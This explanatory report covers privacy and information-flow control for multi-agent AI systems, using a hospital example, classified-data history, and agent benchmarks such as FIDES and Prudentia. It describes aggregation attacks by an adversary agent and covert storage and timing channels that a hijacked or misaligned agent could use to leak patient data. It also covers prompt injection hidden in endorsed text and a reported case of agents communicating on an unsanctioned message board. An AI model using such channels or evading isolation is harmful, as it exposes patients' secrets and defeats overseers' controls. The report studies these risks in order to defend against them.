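Many early researchers assumed that users would reason only from what was in the database. Ashby and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since people also use common sense and knowledge of their field. A language model has broad general knowledge, including which drugs treat which diseases, so it may recognize a diagnosis that a booking clerk would miss. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example with public posts. Someone posts an acceptance email from a computer security conference, with the personal details masked, and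 mentions that it is their first paper. A later post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. An agent can compare these clues with the conference's public list of papers to identify the poster.

### Why classification guides struggle with collections

A classification guide tells staff how to classify each kind of information in a program. An older US Department of Defense (DoD) handbook on writing such guides refers to information that needs no classification "individually or in compilation", so anyone writing a guide has to consider pieces of information both separately and together.

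Some combinations are fairly easy to handle. If names and salaries are sensitive only when combined, a database designer can keep them in separate tables and restrict access to the table that links them. Collections of similar items are much harder to handle. Ashby and colleagues cite an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Classifying the book might protect the total number of staff, the size of each department or the identity of certain employees, and each would call for a different limit on how many entries one person may have.

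An army's list of its units raises the same question. Even if the guide sets a limit for combat units, a reader may be able to estimate the army's strength from its communications units. A limit on each request also doesn't stop a reader from collecting entries a few at a time.

Agencies keep such rules because classifying every item would be worse. Technicians need to know when a circuit fails, and an attacker learns little from one failure. But a complete list of failures may show an attacker where one more would bring down the network. Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers consider this kind of rule fundamentally unsound, and that nobody had an effective mechanism to enforce it. A coordinator agent that arranges hundreds of appointments a day builds up a similar collection through its normal work.

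### Limits on queries

*Secure Databases* (1979) states the problem in terms of two sets. Let K be everything a user knows, including facts from outside the database, and U everything the user may not know. Each answer enlarges K, and the database has failed once the sets overlap:

K ∩ U ≠ ∅

A simple safeguard is to answer only questions about large groups. Suppose the hospital lets a planning agent request totals for groups of at least ten patients. The agent asks how many of Tuesday's patients are having chemotherapy and gets 14. It then asks the same question but excludes patient 731, and gets 13. Both groups are large enough, but the difference reveals that patient 731 is having chemotherapy.

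The database could keep a record of each user's questions and refuse any that would complete such a subtraction. This takes a lot of computation if the users ask many questions, and it blocks some legitimate ones. Two agents with separate logins could also ask one question each and compare the answers. The hospital could prevent this by tracking their questions together, but then one honest agent's questions could cause another's to be refused. Refusals can also leak information, because if the database refuses only when the true answer would expose someone, the refusal suggests what the answer was.

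### Cover values

A database can also show different users different values, a technique called polyinstantiation. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, illustrate it with Flight 007 from Roswell to Area 51. The ground crew have Secret clearances and may see the route, but the cargo, debris from an alien spacecraft, is Top Secret. An empty cargo field would make the crew suspicious, especially as they may watch the loading. The database therefore stores two rows for the flight, and the crew's row lists the cargo as debris from a weather balloon.

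Polyinstantiation also handles clashes between users at different levels. Suppose an uncleared clerk registers a supply ship called *Defiant*, unaware that a secret warship already has that name. If the database rejected the entry, the clerk would learn that another *Defiant* existed. If it overwrote the secret row, it would destroy good data. The database therefore keeps both rows.

After enough such entries, even a fully cleared user may not know what is true. Blaustein and colleagues describe an officer who has to find out during a crisis which ships are near the planet Talos. The database has three rows for the *Enterprise* and two for the *Defiant*, and nothing in it shows which are cover stories, which are mistakes and which describe different ships. In one early design, a single update to a ship's mission and destination left four rows, including two combinations the user never entered.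 Software written for ordinary databases may also behave unpredictably when a ship has several rows. Creating extra rows only for deliberate cover stories avoids many of these problems, but it doesn't hide the clashes.

Cover values are riskier still with agents that act on what they read. If the hospital tells the scheduling agent that the cancer appointment is for physiotherapy, the agent may send the patient the wrong instructions or postpone her visit for someone whose case seems more urgent. A true but vague entry, such as "outpatient appointment", would be safer, and ordinary software could send her the clinic's address directly. The hospital would have to use the same entry for every patient, because using it only for cancer patients would reveal their diagnosis.

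### An adversary with the right questions

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, finds that checks on individual steps do least to address leaks that emerge only from several responses together. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) measured how easily agents leak information this way. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold a table that is harmless on its own. In one, the first agent's table matches customer numbers to names, the second's lists what each customer bought, and the third's lists insurance claims. Together, the tables show that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he is probably worried about his heart.

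An adversary running on Qwen3-32B questioned the agents one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan so that it wouldn't fail just because it didn't know what to ask. They also tested harmless combinations, because agents that block every combination are of little use.

The table shows how often each defence stopped the adversary from learning the secret, followed by how often a harmless request succeeded.

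| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| The list and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
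| Several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| A vote among all the agents | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning apparently gave Qwen and Gemini no protection. The adversary failed to learn 31.1% of the secrets that Qwen's agents held, but the same share of harmless requests to those agents also failed. For Gemini, both figures were 34.1%. The agents seem to have treated the two kinds of request alike, and many of the "blocked" cases may be mistakes by the questioning agent.

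When all the agents vote on an answer, a single objection is enough to refuse it. The agents completed as much harmless work this way as with step-by-step reasoning, and Patil and colleagues consider voting the best compromise. Its advantage is clearest for Gemini. GPT-5 did about as well with only the list and the earlier questions, so a more capable model may not need the elaborate defences. No defence came close to reliably protecting the secret while also allowing the matching harmless request. At best, the agents did both in 61.8% of pairs.

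Every defence except step-by-step reasoning relies on a list of sensitive combinations, which is the hardest part of a classification guide to write. The vote also requires the agents to share their records of what the adversary asked and what they answered, so an intruder who hijacks one voting agent gets the fragments that all of them have released. *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to defences that make a model reason about other people's intentions. The written reasoning may contain the secret, and anyone who can read the reasoning could learn it there.

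### No reconstruction in ordinary work

Ogundoyin and Ikram, whose 485 scenarios showed how a team's structure affects who receives a secret, also tested whether anyone could reconstruct the secret from separate clues. They took all 172,949 suitable pairs of agents in which neither had seen the secret, and had a model judge whether the two agents' views together revealed it. The model flagged 503 pairs. On inspection, 443 contained no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one agent already had the secret word for word. The researchers therefore confirmed no cases of reconstruction among these pairs, and they found none in 3,195 pairs of channels or 2,954 single channels.

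Both results can be right because the experiments tested different things. Patil and colleagues designed every secret so that someone could deduce it, and used an adversary with a plan for collecting the pieces. Ogundoyin and Ikram observed agents doing ordinary work, with a recipient who only read what arrived. Many of the values they tracked were also impossible to deduce. For example, appointment times and job titles might well reveal a diagnosis, but no combination of them reveals a phone number.

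The zero is also less conclusive than it seems for a test of 172,949 pairs. The pairs come from at most 485 scenarios, many of which repeat the same secret across six differently connected teams, so they are far from independent. The researchers checked every case the model flagged but not those it passed over. Testing pairs also misses any secret that takes three agents' views to reconstruct. Still, the result is good evidence that direct disclosure is the more urgent problem in everyday work. It is weaker evidence about a hospital that deals with a cancer clinic, where two permitted facts are enough to reveal the diagnosis.

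Leaks also build up over a conversation. In runs of up to 20 turns, about 60% of first-time disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and files came in the second and third turns. Another 22% came in the last ten turns, so a short test would miss many of these.

### Leakage along a chain of agents

In a chain, each agent works on what the one before it produced. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyse how much the final output of such a chain can reveal. Agent i has its own secret Sᵢ and produces an output Oᵢ. Suppose each output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret, measured as mutual information, so I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. Asif and Amiri prove that the last of N outputs reveals no more about all the secrets together than this:

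I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

If five agents each have the same limit ε, the total is 31ε. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage can grow exponentially along a chain, and that the first agents matter most.

However, the doubling comes from the way they wrote the proof. Their assumptions, which include that the secrets are independent of one another, also allow a tighter limit:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N₋₁ | S_N) ≤ ε_N + I(O_N₋₁; S₁, …, S_N₋₁)

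The last agent can reveal at most ε_N about its own secret, and it can't pass on more about the earlier secrets than it received. The same argument applies to each earlier agent, so the total leak is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 5ε for five agents with the same limit ε. Leaks can add up along such a chain, but they can't double at every step. The total can grow with the number of agents, so a limit on each agent isn't a limit on the team.

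Longer chains leaked more in the experiments. With a small LLaMA model answering medical questions, the average amount each agent revealed about its own secret rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, even though the fourth agent's job was to rewrite the material for privacy and the fifth's was to check compliance. The theorem doesn't explain the increase, because it takes each agent's own leakage as given. The secrets were things like private instructions and internal routing data, so the figures may not apply to patients' records.

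Asif and Amiri then trained the agents with a penalty for revealing their secrets. This reduced the five-agent figure from 1.05 to 0.14, but it also lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 87% to 81%. The method requires access to the models' weights, which a hospital that rents its models usually doesn't have.

### The confinement problem

A person can infer a secret without help from anyone who knows it, since all the clues are available to them. A covert channel requires someone or something with access to the secret to send a signal. In the hospital, that could be a hijacked agent or one with aims of its own.

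The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in 1973. A customer runs another party's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks its messages and files, the program could use the processor heavily to signal a 1 and lightly to signal a 0, and the owner could read the signal by timing another program on the same machine. A hospital faces the same problem when it gives patient records to a supplier's scheduling agent.

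Engineers distinguish two kinds of covert channel. In a storage channel, the sender changes something the receiver can detect, such as whether a file exists. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. The clash over the name *Defiant* could serve as a storage channel if the database rejected duplicates. A malicious program with access to secret records could create or delete a record for a ship with that name, and an uncleared partner could try to register the name and see whether the database refused it. Each attempt would carry one bit. Polyinstantiation closes this channel because the database accepts the name either way.

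### Measuring a channel and limiting it

The Pentagon's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, required developers of the more trusted systems to search for covert channels and to measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Under its guidelines, more than 100 bits per second was high and less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. The guidelines also recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

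These rates offer much better protection for large files than for short secrets:

| Secret | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One illness out of 1,000 | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | 0.3 seconds | 33 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| 256-bit encryption key | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes |
| File of one megabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |

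A channel that would take three months to leak a one-megabyte file can leak a patient's diagnosis in ten seconds. Hospitals therefore need much lower rate limits than the Orange Book's, or a limit on total bits as well as the rate.

The aim became to reduce leakage, because closing every channel would mean giving up sharing. Two programs on one processor can affect each other's speed, and two users of one database can encounter each other's records. Lampson had already observed that disguising all of a program's effects could take substantial resources, and that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit the channel's capacity.

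Adding noise is a common way to do this, but it rarely reduces the capacity to zero. Suppose each signal carries one bit and random delays cause the receiver to misread it with probability p. The capacity per signal is then:

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no errors, C is one bit. If the receiver misreads 40% of the signals, C falls to about 0.03 bits. A phone number would then take at least 1,100 signals instead of 34, but a patient sender could still get it through. The capacity reaches zero only at p = ½, when the receiver's observations are unrelated to the sender's actions.

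### The NRL Pump

A system that sends messages through a data diode can't tell whether they arrived or whether to slow down. If the more sensitive system acknowledges each message directly, however, a malicious program there can signal by varying the delay. The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed its Pump in the 1990s as a compromise. It works like this:

1. The less sensitive system sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
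2. The Pump forwards the message and notes how long the more sensitive system takes to acknowledge it.
3. The Pump sends its own acknowledgment to the original sender after a random delay, based on the average of many recent response times.

One unusually slow response barely changes the average response time, so the sender learns almost nothing from it. If the more sensitive system is slow for a long time, the average rises and the sender slows down, which helps keep the buffer from overflowing. A malicious program on that system can also send signals this way, by staying slow or fast for long periods. The Pump leaves this small channel open in return for reliable delivery.

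The hospital has a similar problem with its replies to the clinic. If the coordinator can choose any second of an eight-hour day to send a message, the timing can carry up to 14.8 bits, more than the 12.55 bits in the guard's four fixed fields. A guard that sent replies only once an hour would reduce this to three bits. Patients would wait longer for confirmation, and an urgent change might have to go by telephone.

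Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for signals that agents send unintentionally. They compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret and in which no agent had disclosed it. They used a statistical model to try to tell the runs in each pair apart from features such as the number of tool calls. The model did no better than chance after one turn or after twenty, but was right 56.6% of the time after five. They don't count this as a leak because they always generated the same member of each pair first, and the order could explain the difference. No agent in the test was trying to send a signal, so the result doesn't apply to deliberate covert channels.

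### Shared infrastructure as a channel

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026). A list of the channels between agents therefore has to include the infrastructure they share as well as the routes that designers built for their messages.

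Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, a method from the early 1980s, is a practical starting point. The analyst lists everything that two programs share, then marks which programs can change each item and which can detect the change. Wherever one program can change something and another can detect it, there may be a channel. For the hospital, part of the list might look like this:

| Shared item | What one agent can change | What another may notice |
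|---|---|---|
| Appointment calendar | It holds or releases a time | Whether the time is free |
| Folder | It creates, renames or deletes a file | The list of file names |
| Usage allowance for a model | It makes many requests or few | Whether its own requests slow down |

The hospital could give each compartment its own folder and a fixed share of the usage allowance. A busy scheduling agent then couldn't slow down the billing agent, whether by accident or to send a signal, but it also couldn't borrow the billing agent's unused capacity. The calendar is harder to divide, because the agents need to see which times are free to avoid double-booking patients. Ordinary software could limit how often an agent may hold and release a time, which would slow the channel down, and could record every change, which would make the channel's use easier to spot.

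## What the restrictions cost in useful work

A hospital that limits how often its agents may hold and release appointment times will also book patients more slowly. Most other controls also hinder useful work. Governments have dealt with this for decades and publish some figures on it, but none for what is probably the largest loss, the work that people couldn't do because they lacked information. Researchers who test AI agents have begun to count how often an agent has to stop and ask a person.

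### Overclassification and the queue for release

Officials overclassify when they give information more protection than the likely harm from its release would justify, and they are rarely punished for it.

Inspectors examined 161 classified documents at five federal agencies and found errors in 34% of them, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the 34% doesn't measure overclassification. Problems with the agencies' classification guides may help more to explain why overclassification happens. Only one of the nine guides the inspectors examined met every requirement. Two didn't specify a level for each kind of information, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgment. At one agency, nobody the inspectors interviewed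 knew that a guide existed. Staff without a usable guide have to guess, and guessing too high is safer for them.

Anyone may ask an agency to declassify a document. If the agency refuses, the last resort is the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were ineligible or that the applicants had withdrawn. It received 34 new appeals, and about 1,200 were waiting. At that net reduction of 24 a year, the panel would need about 50 years to clear the queue. One of the 14 appeals, evidently filed in 2014, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the panel released those documents in full.

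The panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents it reviewed, which suggests that agencies withhold too much. But this result is little evidence about recent secrets, because people presumably appeal when they expect to win and some of the documents were decades old.

More staff would help, but agencies already employ the equivalent of 1,384 full-time workers on declassification. State Department officials told a public meeting in June 2024 that people could no longer keep up with the diplomatic cables due for review. By then the department had used AI to help review 450,000 cables. In November 2026, the Defense Department introduced a new system for its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

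Even the direct financial cost is uncertain. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office can't tell whether spending changed that much or agencies counted it differently.

The harm to current work is even harder to measure. Members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, warned in November 2025 that chronic overclassification impedes the rapid sharing of intelligence, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board does not estimate the delay. Its main example is the records of the 9/11 Commission, which criticized agencies for sharing too little and wanted its own records made public. More than two decades after the attacks, the government has still not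 declassified 17 of the commission's interview transcripts and its 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received beforehand.

### Slow approvals and the ways around them

Guards between networks take years to build and approve, as the Army found with its link for identification numbers. Loughry (2014), in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, attributes the demand for rigorous testing partly to the tendency of classified data owners to distrust other owners, other networks, their own users and the developers of guards. Each owner's caution is reasonable, but a link that serves several owners may have to satisfy them all.

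People who can't wait for a secure system use a less secure one. During the war in Afghanistan, American forces used unencrypted links to drones because they feared that involving the National Security Agency's bureaucracy would make the drones unusable. The British cabinet met over Zoom during the coronavirus pandemic because the government's encrypted video terminals were classified, so ministers couldn't take them home. The stricter systems therefore protected neither the drone links nor the cabinet meetings.

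Official figures don't show how common this is. ExecutiveGov reported that the American agency responsible for contractors' security recorded 815 violations in more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information was found on an unclassified system. That category covers both attaching the wrong file by mistake and using ordinary email because the approved system was too slow.

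### Why multilevel computers found few buyers

The Pentagon's Orange Book sorted products into classes. Class C2 required audit records and access controls that users could set for their own files. Class B1 added labels and the ban on writing information to a lower classification level. Classes B2, B3 and A1 required increasingly strong evidence that the controls worked, including a formally verified design at A1. When the book appeared in 1983, vendors were expected to start at C2 and move up to higher classes, and the evaluation center's staff called B1 "training wheels".

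Lipner (2015) reports in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that vendors completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting repeats for new versions, but only 15 were at B2 or above. In 1990, Digital Equipment canceled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consulting company rather than continue to market it. A 1987 government policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, which have no labels.

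Part of the trouble was the evaluation itself. Evaluators asked for design documents that the book didn't require at the lower classes, and vendors hired people to write them just for the evaluators. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. The systems were also expensive to own, because customers had to rewrite many of their programs and retrain administrators. Some customers installed the systems without using the multilevel features.

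The controls also made work harder. The Naval Research Laboratory tested military email built on the Bell–LaPadula rules and found it almost unusable, because people constantly had to handle messages at several security levels. Exceptions to the rules made such systems workable but weakened the security guarantee. Informal reports suggest that the same kind of controls were useful at an Air Force computing center, so their usefulness may depend largely on how often a job crosses levels. Commercial customers wanted the labels even less, and the National Academies observed in 1991 that many Unix customers "still choose freedom over safety".

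Lipner, whose comments influenced the Orange Book, concludes that its harms appear to outweigh its benefits. He notes that by the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. But most of those evaluated products were in the lower classes, so their record is weak evidence about A1 systems.

Defenders of strict controls say buyers never gave the technology a fair trial. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, Schell, a retired Air Force colonel and former deputy director of the evaluation center, blames vested interests and government policy. He argues that security companies earn money from insecure products and that intelligence agencies benefit from flaws they can exploit. He also says the government discouraged customers from buying commercial secure systems by promising its own. He lists NetTop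 and MILS among the projects that never delivered a system verified to the A1 standard.

Schell has a stake in the argument because he helped found companies that sold high-assurance systems, and some of his evidence is secondhand. His point about exports is stronger. He cites a 1991 paper that named American export controls as a major reason for canceling a secure virtual machine product, apparently the one Digital dropped. This fits Lipner's explanation well enough, since limits on sales abroad shrink a product's market. But neither export law nor vested interests explain why the Navy's own email trial went so badly.

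The defenders also point to reduced patching, a benefit that buyers may overlook. In Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy*, one of them argues that a high-assurance system should never need security patches, and former National Security Agency staff recall running a Multics computer unpatched for several years. An organization that patches its software every month might value that, but the Multics example would be more convincing with evidence that attackers had tried and failed to break in.

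### How to count an agent's interruptions

In earlier published tests of AI agents, label-based rules also lowered task completion, by up to 30%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison was unfair. Some of them helped build FIDES, Microsoft's label-based system, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument is sound.

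In the earlier tests, when the software blocked a guarded agent's action, the agent could not ask a person for permission. The unguarded agent it was compared with could take any action, as if a person had approved everything in advance. In practice, many agents ask before they do anything consequential. GitHub Copilot, for example, can read files on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

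Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that put both agents on the same footing. Let v be the number of actions in a run that need a person's approval. Then:

approvals on completed tasks = the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone, and TCR@∞ is the share it finishes with as many approvals as it needs.

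The following numbers are invented. Two coordinators attempt the same five hospital tasks. The first asks before every consequential action, and the second asks only when an action breaks a label rule.

| Task | Approvals, always asks | Approvals, label rules |
|---|---|---|
| Book a procedure | 2 | 0 |
| Send a bill | 1 | 0 |
| Answer the clinic's question | 1 | 1 |
| Move three appointments at the clinic's request | 3 | 3 |
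| Correct a patient's record | Not completed | Not completed |

The first coordinator needs seven approvals and the second needs four. Their completion rates are:

| | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 | TCR@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Label rules | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

With the same number of approvals, the second coordinator never does worse than the first. The older kind of comparison would make labels appear to cut the completed work in half, because it compares the second coordinator's 40% without approvals with the first one's 80% with unlimited approvals.

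The approval count means little without the completion rate, because it leaves out failed tasks. An agent can lower its count by failing at the tasks that need the most approvals. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals across AgentDojo's 97 tasks and completed 56.3% of them, while an agent that always asked needed 59.4 approvals and completed 72.2%.

### One approval in place of ten

An agent under FIDES can open the outside text that the software hides from it, but this makes its context untrusted, and every consequential action afterwards needs approval. The agent doesn't know the rules, so it may open text unnecessarily and discover the consequence only when the software blocks its next step.

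Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, shows the agent which rule applies to each tool and whether its context is still trusted. Before opening hidden text, the agent has to explain why it needs to and list its next planned actions. The same software still enforces the rules, so bad planning by the agent causes extra interruptions but no breach.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which means vouching for it as trusted. Suppose the clinic sends the hospital a list of ten appointments to move. If the coordinator opens the list without endorsement, a nurse has to approve each of the ten changes, but if she reads and endorses the list first, the coordinator can make them all after one interruption. Some tasks need neither endorsement nor approval. In one test run, the agent had to summarize some calendar entries and find a link in an email. It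 was only going to show the results to the user, so it opened the text and finished without an interruption.

Endorsement saves time because it gives the text more authority. If the clinic's list also contains an instruction to send out a patient's record and the nurse overlooks it, the coordinator may trust that instruction too. With ten separate approvals, the nurse would see the unexpected action before it happened, unless she had stopped reading the requests by then.

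### What the tests found

Kolluri and colleagues ran each AgentDojo experiment five times without attacks. The table gives the average number of approvals on completed tasks, followed by the share of all tasks completed without any approval.

| Model | Always asks | Basic label control | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 / 28.0% | 39.4 / 38.4% | 7.8 / 50.3% | 23.8 / 42.5% |
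| o3-mini | 48.2 / 24.3% | 32.4 / 35.5% | 18.8 / 50.1% | 16.4 / 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 / 32.8% | 34.6 / 42.5% | 36.8 / 53.2% | 19.2 / 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 / 35.1% | 40.4 / 43.4% | 41.3 / 57.1% | 7.3 / 72.7% |

Basic label control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with always asking, and the agent completed exactly as many tasks. The paper's main claim is that Prudentia reduces approvals further, by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. That figure is for o4-mini, and other models had both better and worse results. With GPT-5, approvals fell from 41.3 to 7.3, a factor of more than five. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES, though it also completed somewhat more tasks. The design evidently depends on a model that can plan its work around the rules.

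The GPT-5 row offers the strongest support for strict controls. Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without asking anyone, while the agent that always asked completed 72.3% with unlimited approvals. On this benchmark, with a strong model, the security rules reduced the number of tasks completed very little, if at all.

With GPT-4o, a task cost about four to ten times as much to run under Prudentia as under basic label control, because the agent takes extra planning steps and reads longer instructions. The average was still under seven cents per task in every setting, and the researchers hadn't tried to reduce it.

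Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. An agent that always asked for approval needed between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task on average. Attackers diverted that agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks. However, WASP's ordinary tasks consist of posting a comment or upvoting a post. They are unusually easy for a system that hides untrusted text, because the agent never has to read that text to know what to do next. Reading a clinic's reply and acting on its conditions is much closer to AgentDojo's harder tasks.

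### Whether people can approve at volume

For these counts, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would grant every approval on a completed task and stop any action that came from an attack. No people took part in the experiments.

With GPT-5, the agent that always asked needed about 0.74 approvals per completed task, and Prudentia needed about 0.09. If a hospital's agents completed 500 similar tasks a day, staff would receive about 370 requests from the agent that always asked and about 47 from Prudentia. If each request took 30 seconds to review (an invented figure), staff would need about three hours a day for the agent that always asked and less than half an hour for Prudentia.

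Inattention is a larger worry than the three hours. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they start to approve them without reading. They cite work from 2011 on how people respond to alerts in clinical software and from 2016 on weariness with security measures in general. The idea is plausible, but this work predates today's agents, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is for them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar warning about people who review messages at a guard. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a nurse who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and she sees nothing in her daily work that would make her slow down.

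Classified practice shows the opposite failure, in which review is careful but slow. The appeals panel evidently reads requests before approving them, and it decided 14 appeals in a year. Careful review creates a queue, and when the queue delays patients, somebody will look for a faster way. Reducing the number of requests helps with both unread approvals and delays, so the approval count is worth measuring even though it assumes perfect reviewers.

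Label rules can safely remove only some requests for human approval, because the people who review them also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a booking for the wrong patient. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label control can replace only approvals whose purpose is security. A hospital that required a nurse to check bookings for medical reasons would still need her to check them.

### Confidentiality costs more than these tests show

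AgentDojo and WASP mainly test whether outsiders can hijack an agent, so these figures mostly show how integrity rules affect useful work. The researchers' policy has the same exemption as in Flowsh's tests: an agent with a trusted context may send data to anyone without asking. The published counts therefore leave out the extra requests needed to catch a coordinator sending a diagnosis to the wrong place by mistake.

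Kolluri and colleagues considered letting Prudentia ask for declassification as well as endorsement, but left it out because whether someone may receive private information depends heavily on the situation. A nurse can read a list from the clinic and decide that it is genuine, whatever the coordinator does with it next. But she can't sensibly clear a diagnosis for release to everyone, because the oncologist should have it and the billing agent shouldn't. Prudentia therefore asks for approval of each disclosure, so it doesn't avoid nine in ten approvals for secrets as it does for endorsements.

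The number of decisions also grows differently, because each item of data needs a decision for each recipient. If the hospital has four items and three other agents, that makes 12 decisions. With the 29 sensitive fields in a typical *AgentLeak* scenario and the same three agents, it would be 87. A written policy can settle most of them in advance, but somebody has to write it and keep it up to date.

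Good lists can keep the loss of useful work small. *AgentLeak*'s interceptor, which used experts' lists, lowered task success by only 4.7 percentage points, while blocking all sensitive data in other scenarios left more than a third of the tasks unfinished. The amount of work lost seems to depend mostly on how well somebody has described what each recipient needs.

Ordinary computers do more to protect integrity than confidentiality. Windows labels the browser and its downloads as low-integrity and by default stops them from changing a user's other files. It also offers a rule against reading higher-integrity files but leaves it off, partly because malicious software could use the rule to hide. A malicious program in the browser may therefore be unable to change a patient's file but still able to copy it.

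A confidentiality rule can also do harm that nobody notices. An agent stops when an integrity rule blocks a payment, so a person finds out, but an agent may carry on without a fact that the coordinator withholds. If the scheduling agent books too early a date because nobody told it about the blood thinner, a benchmark that checks only for a valid booking would count the task as completed.
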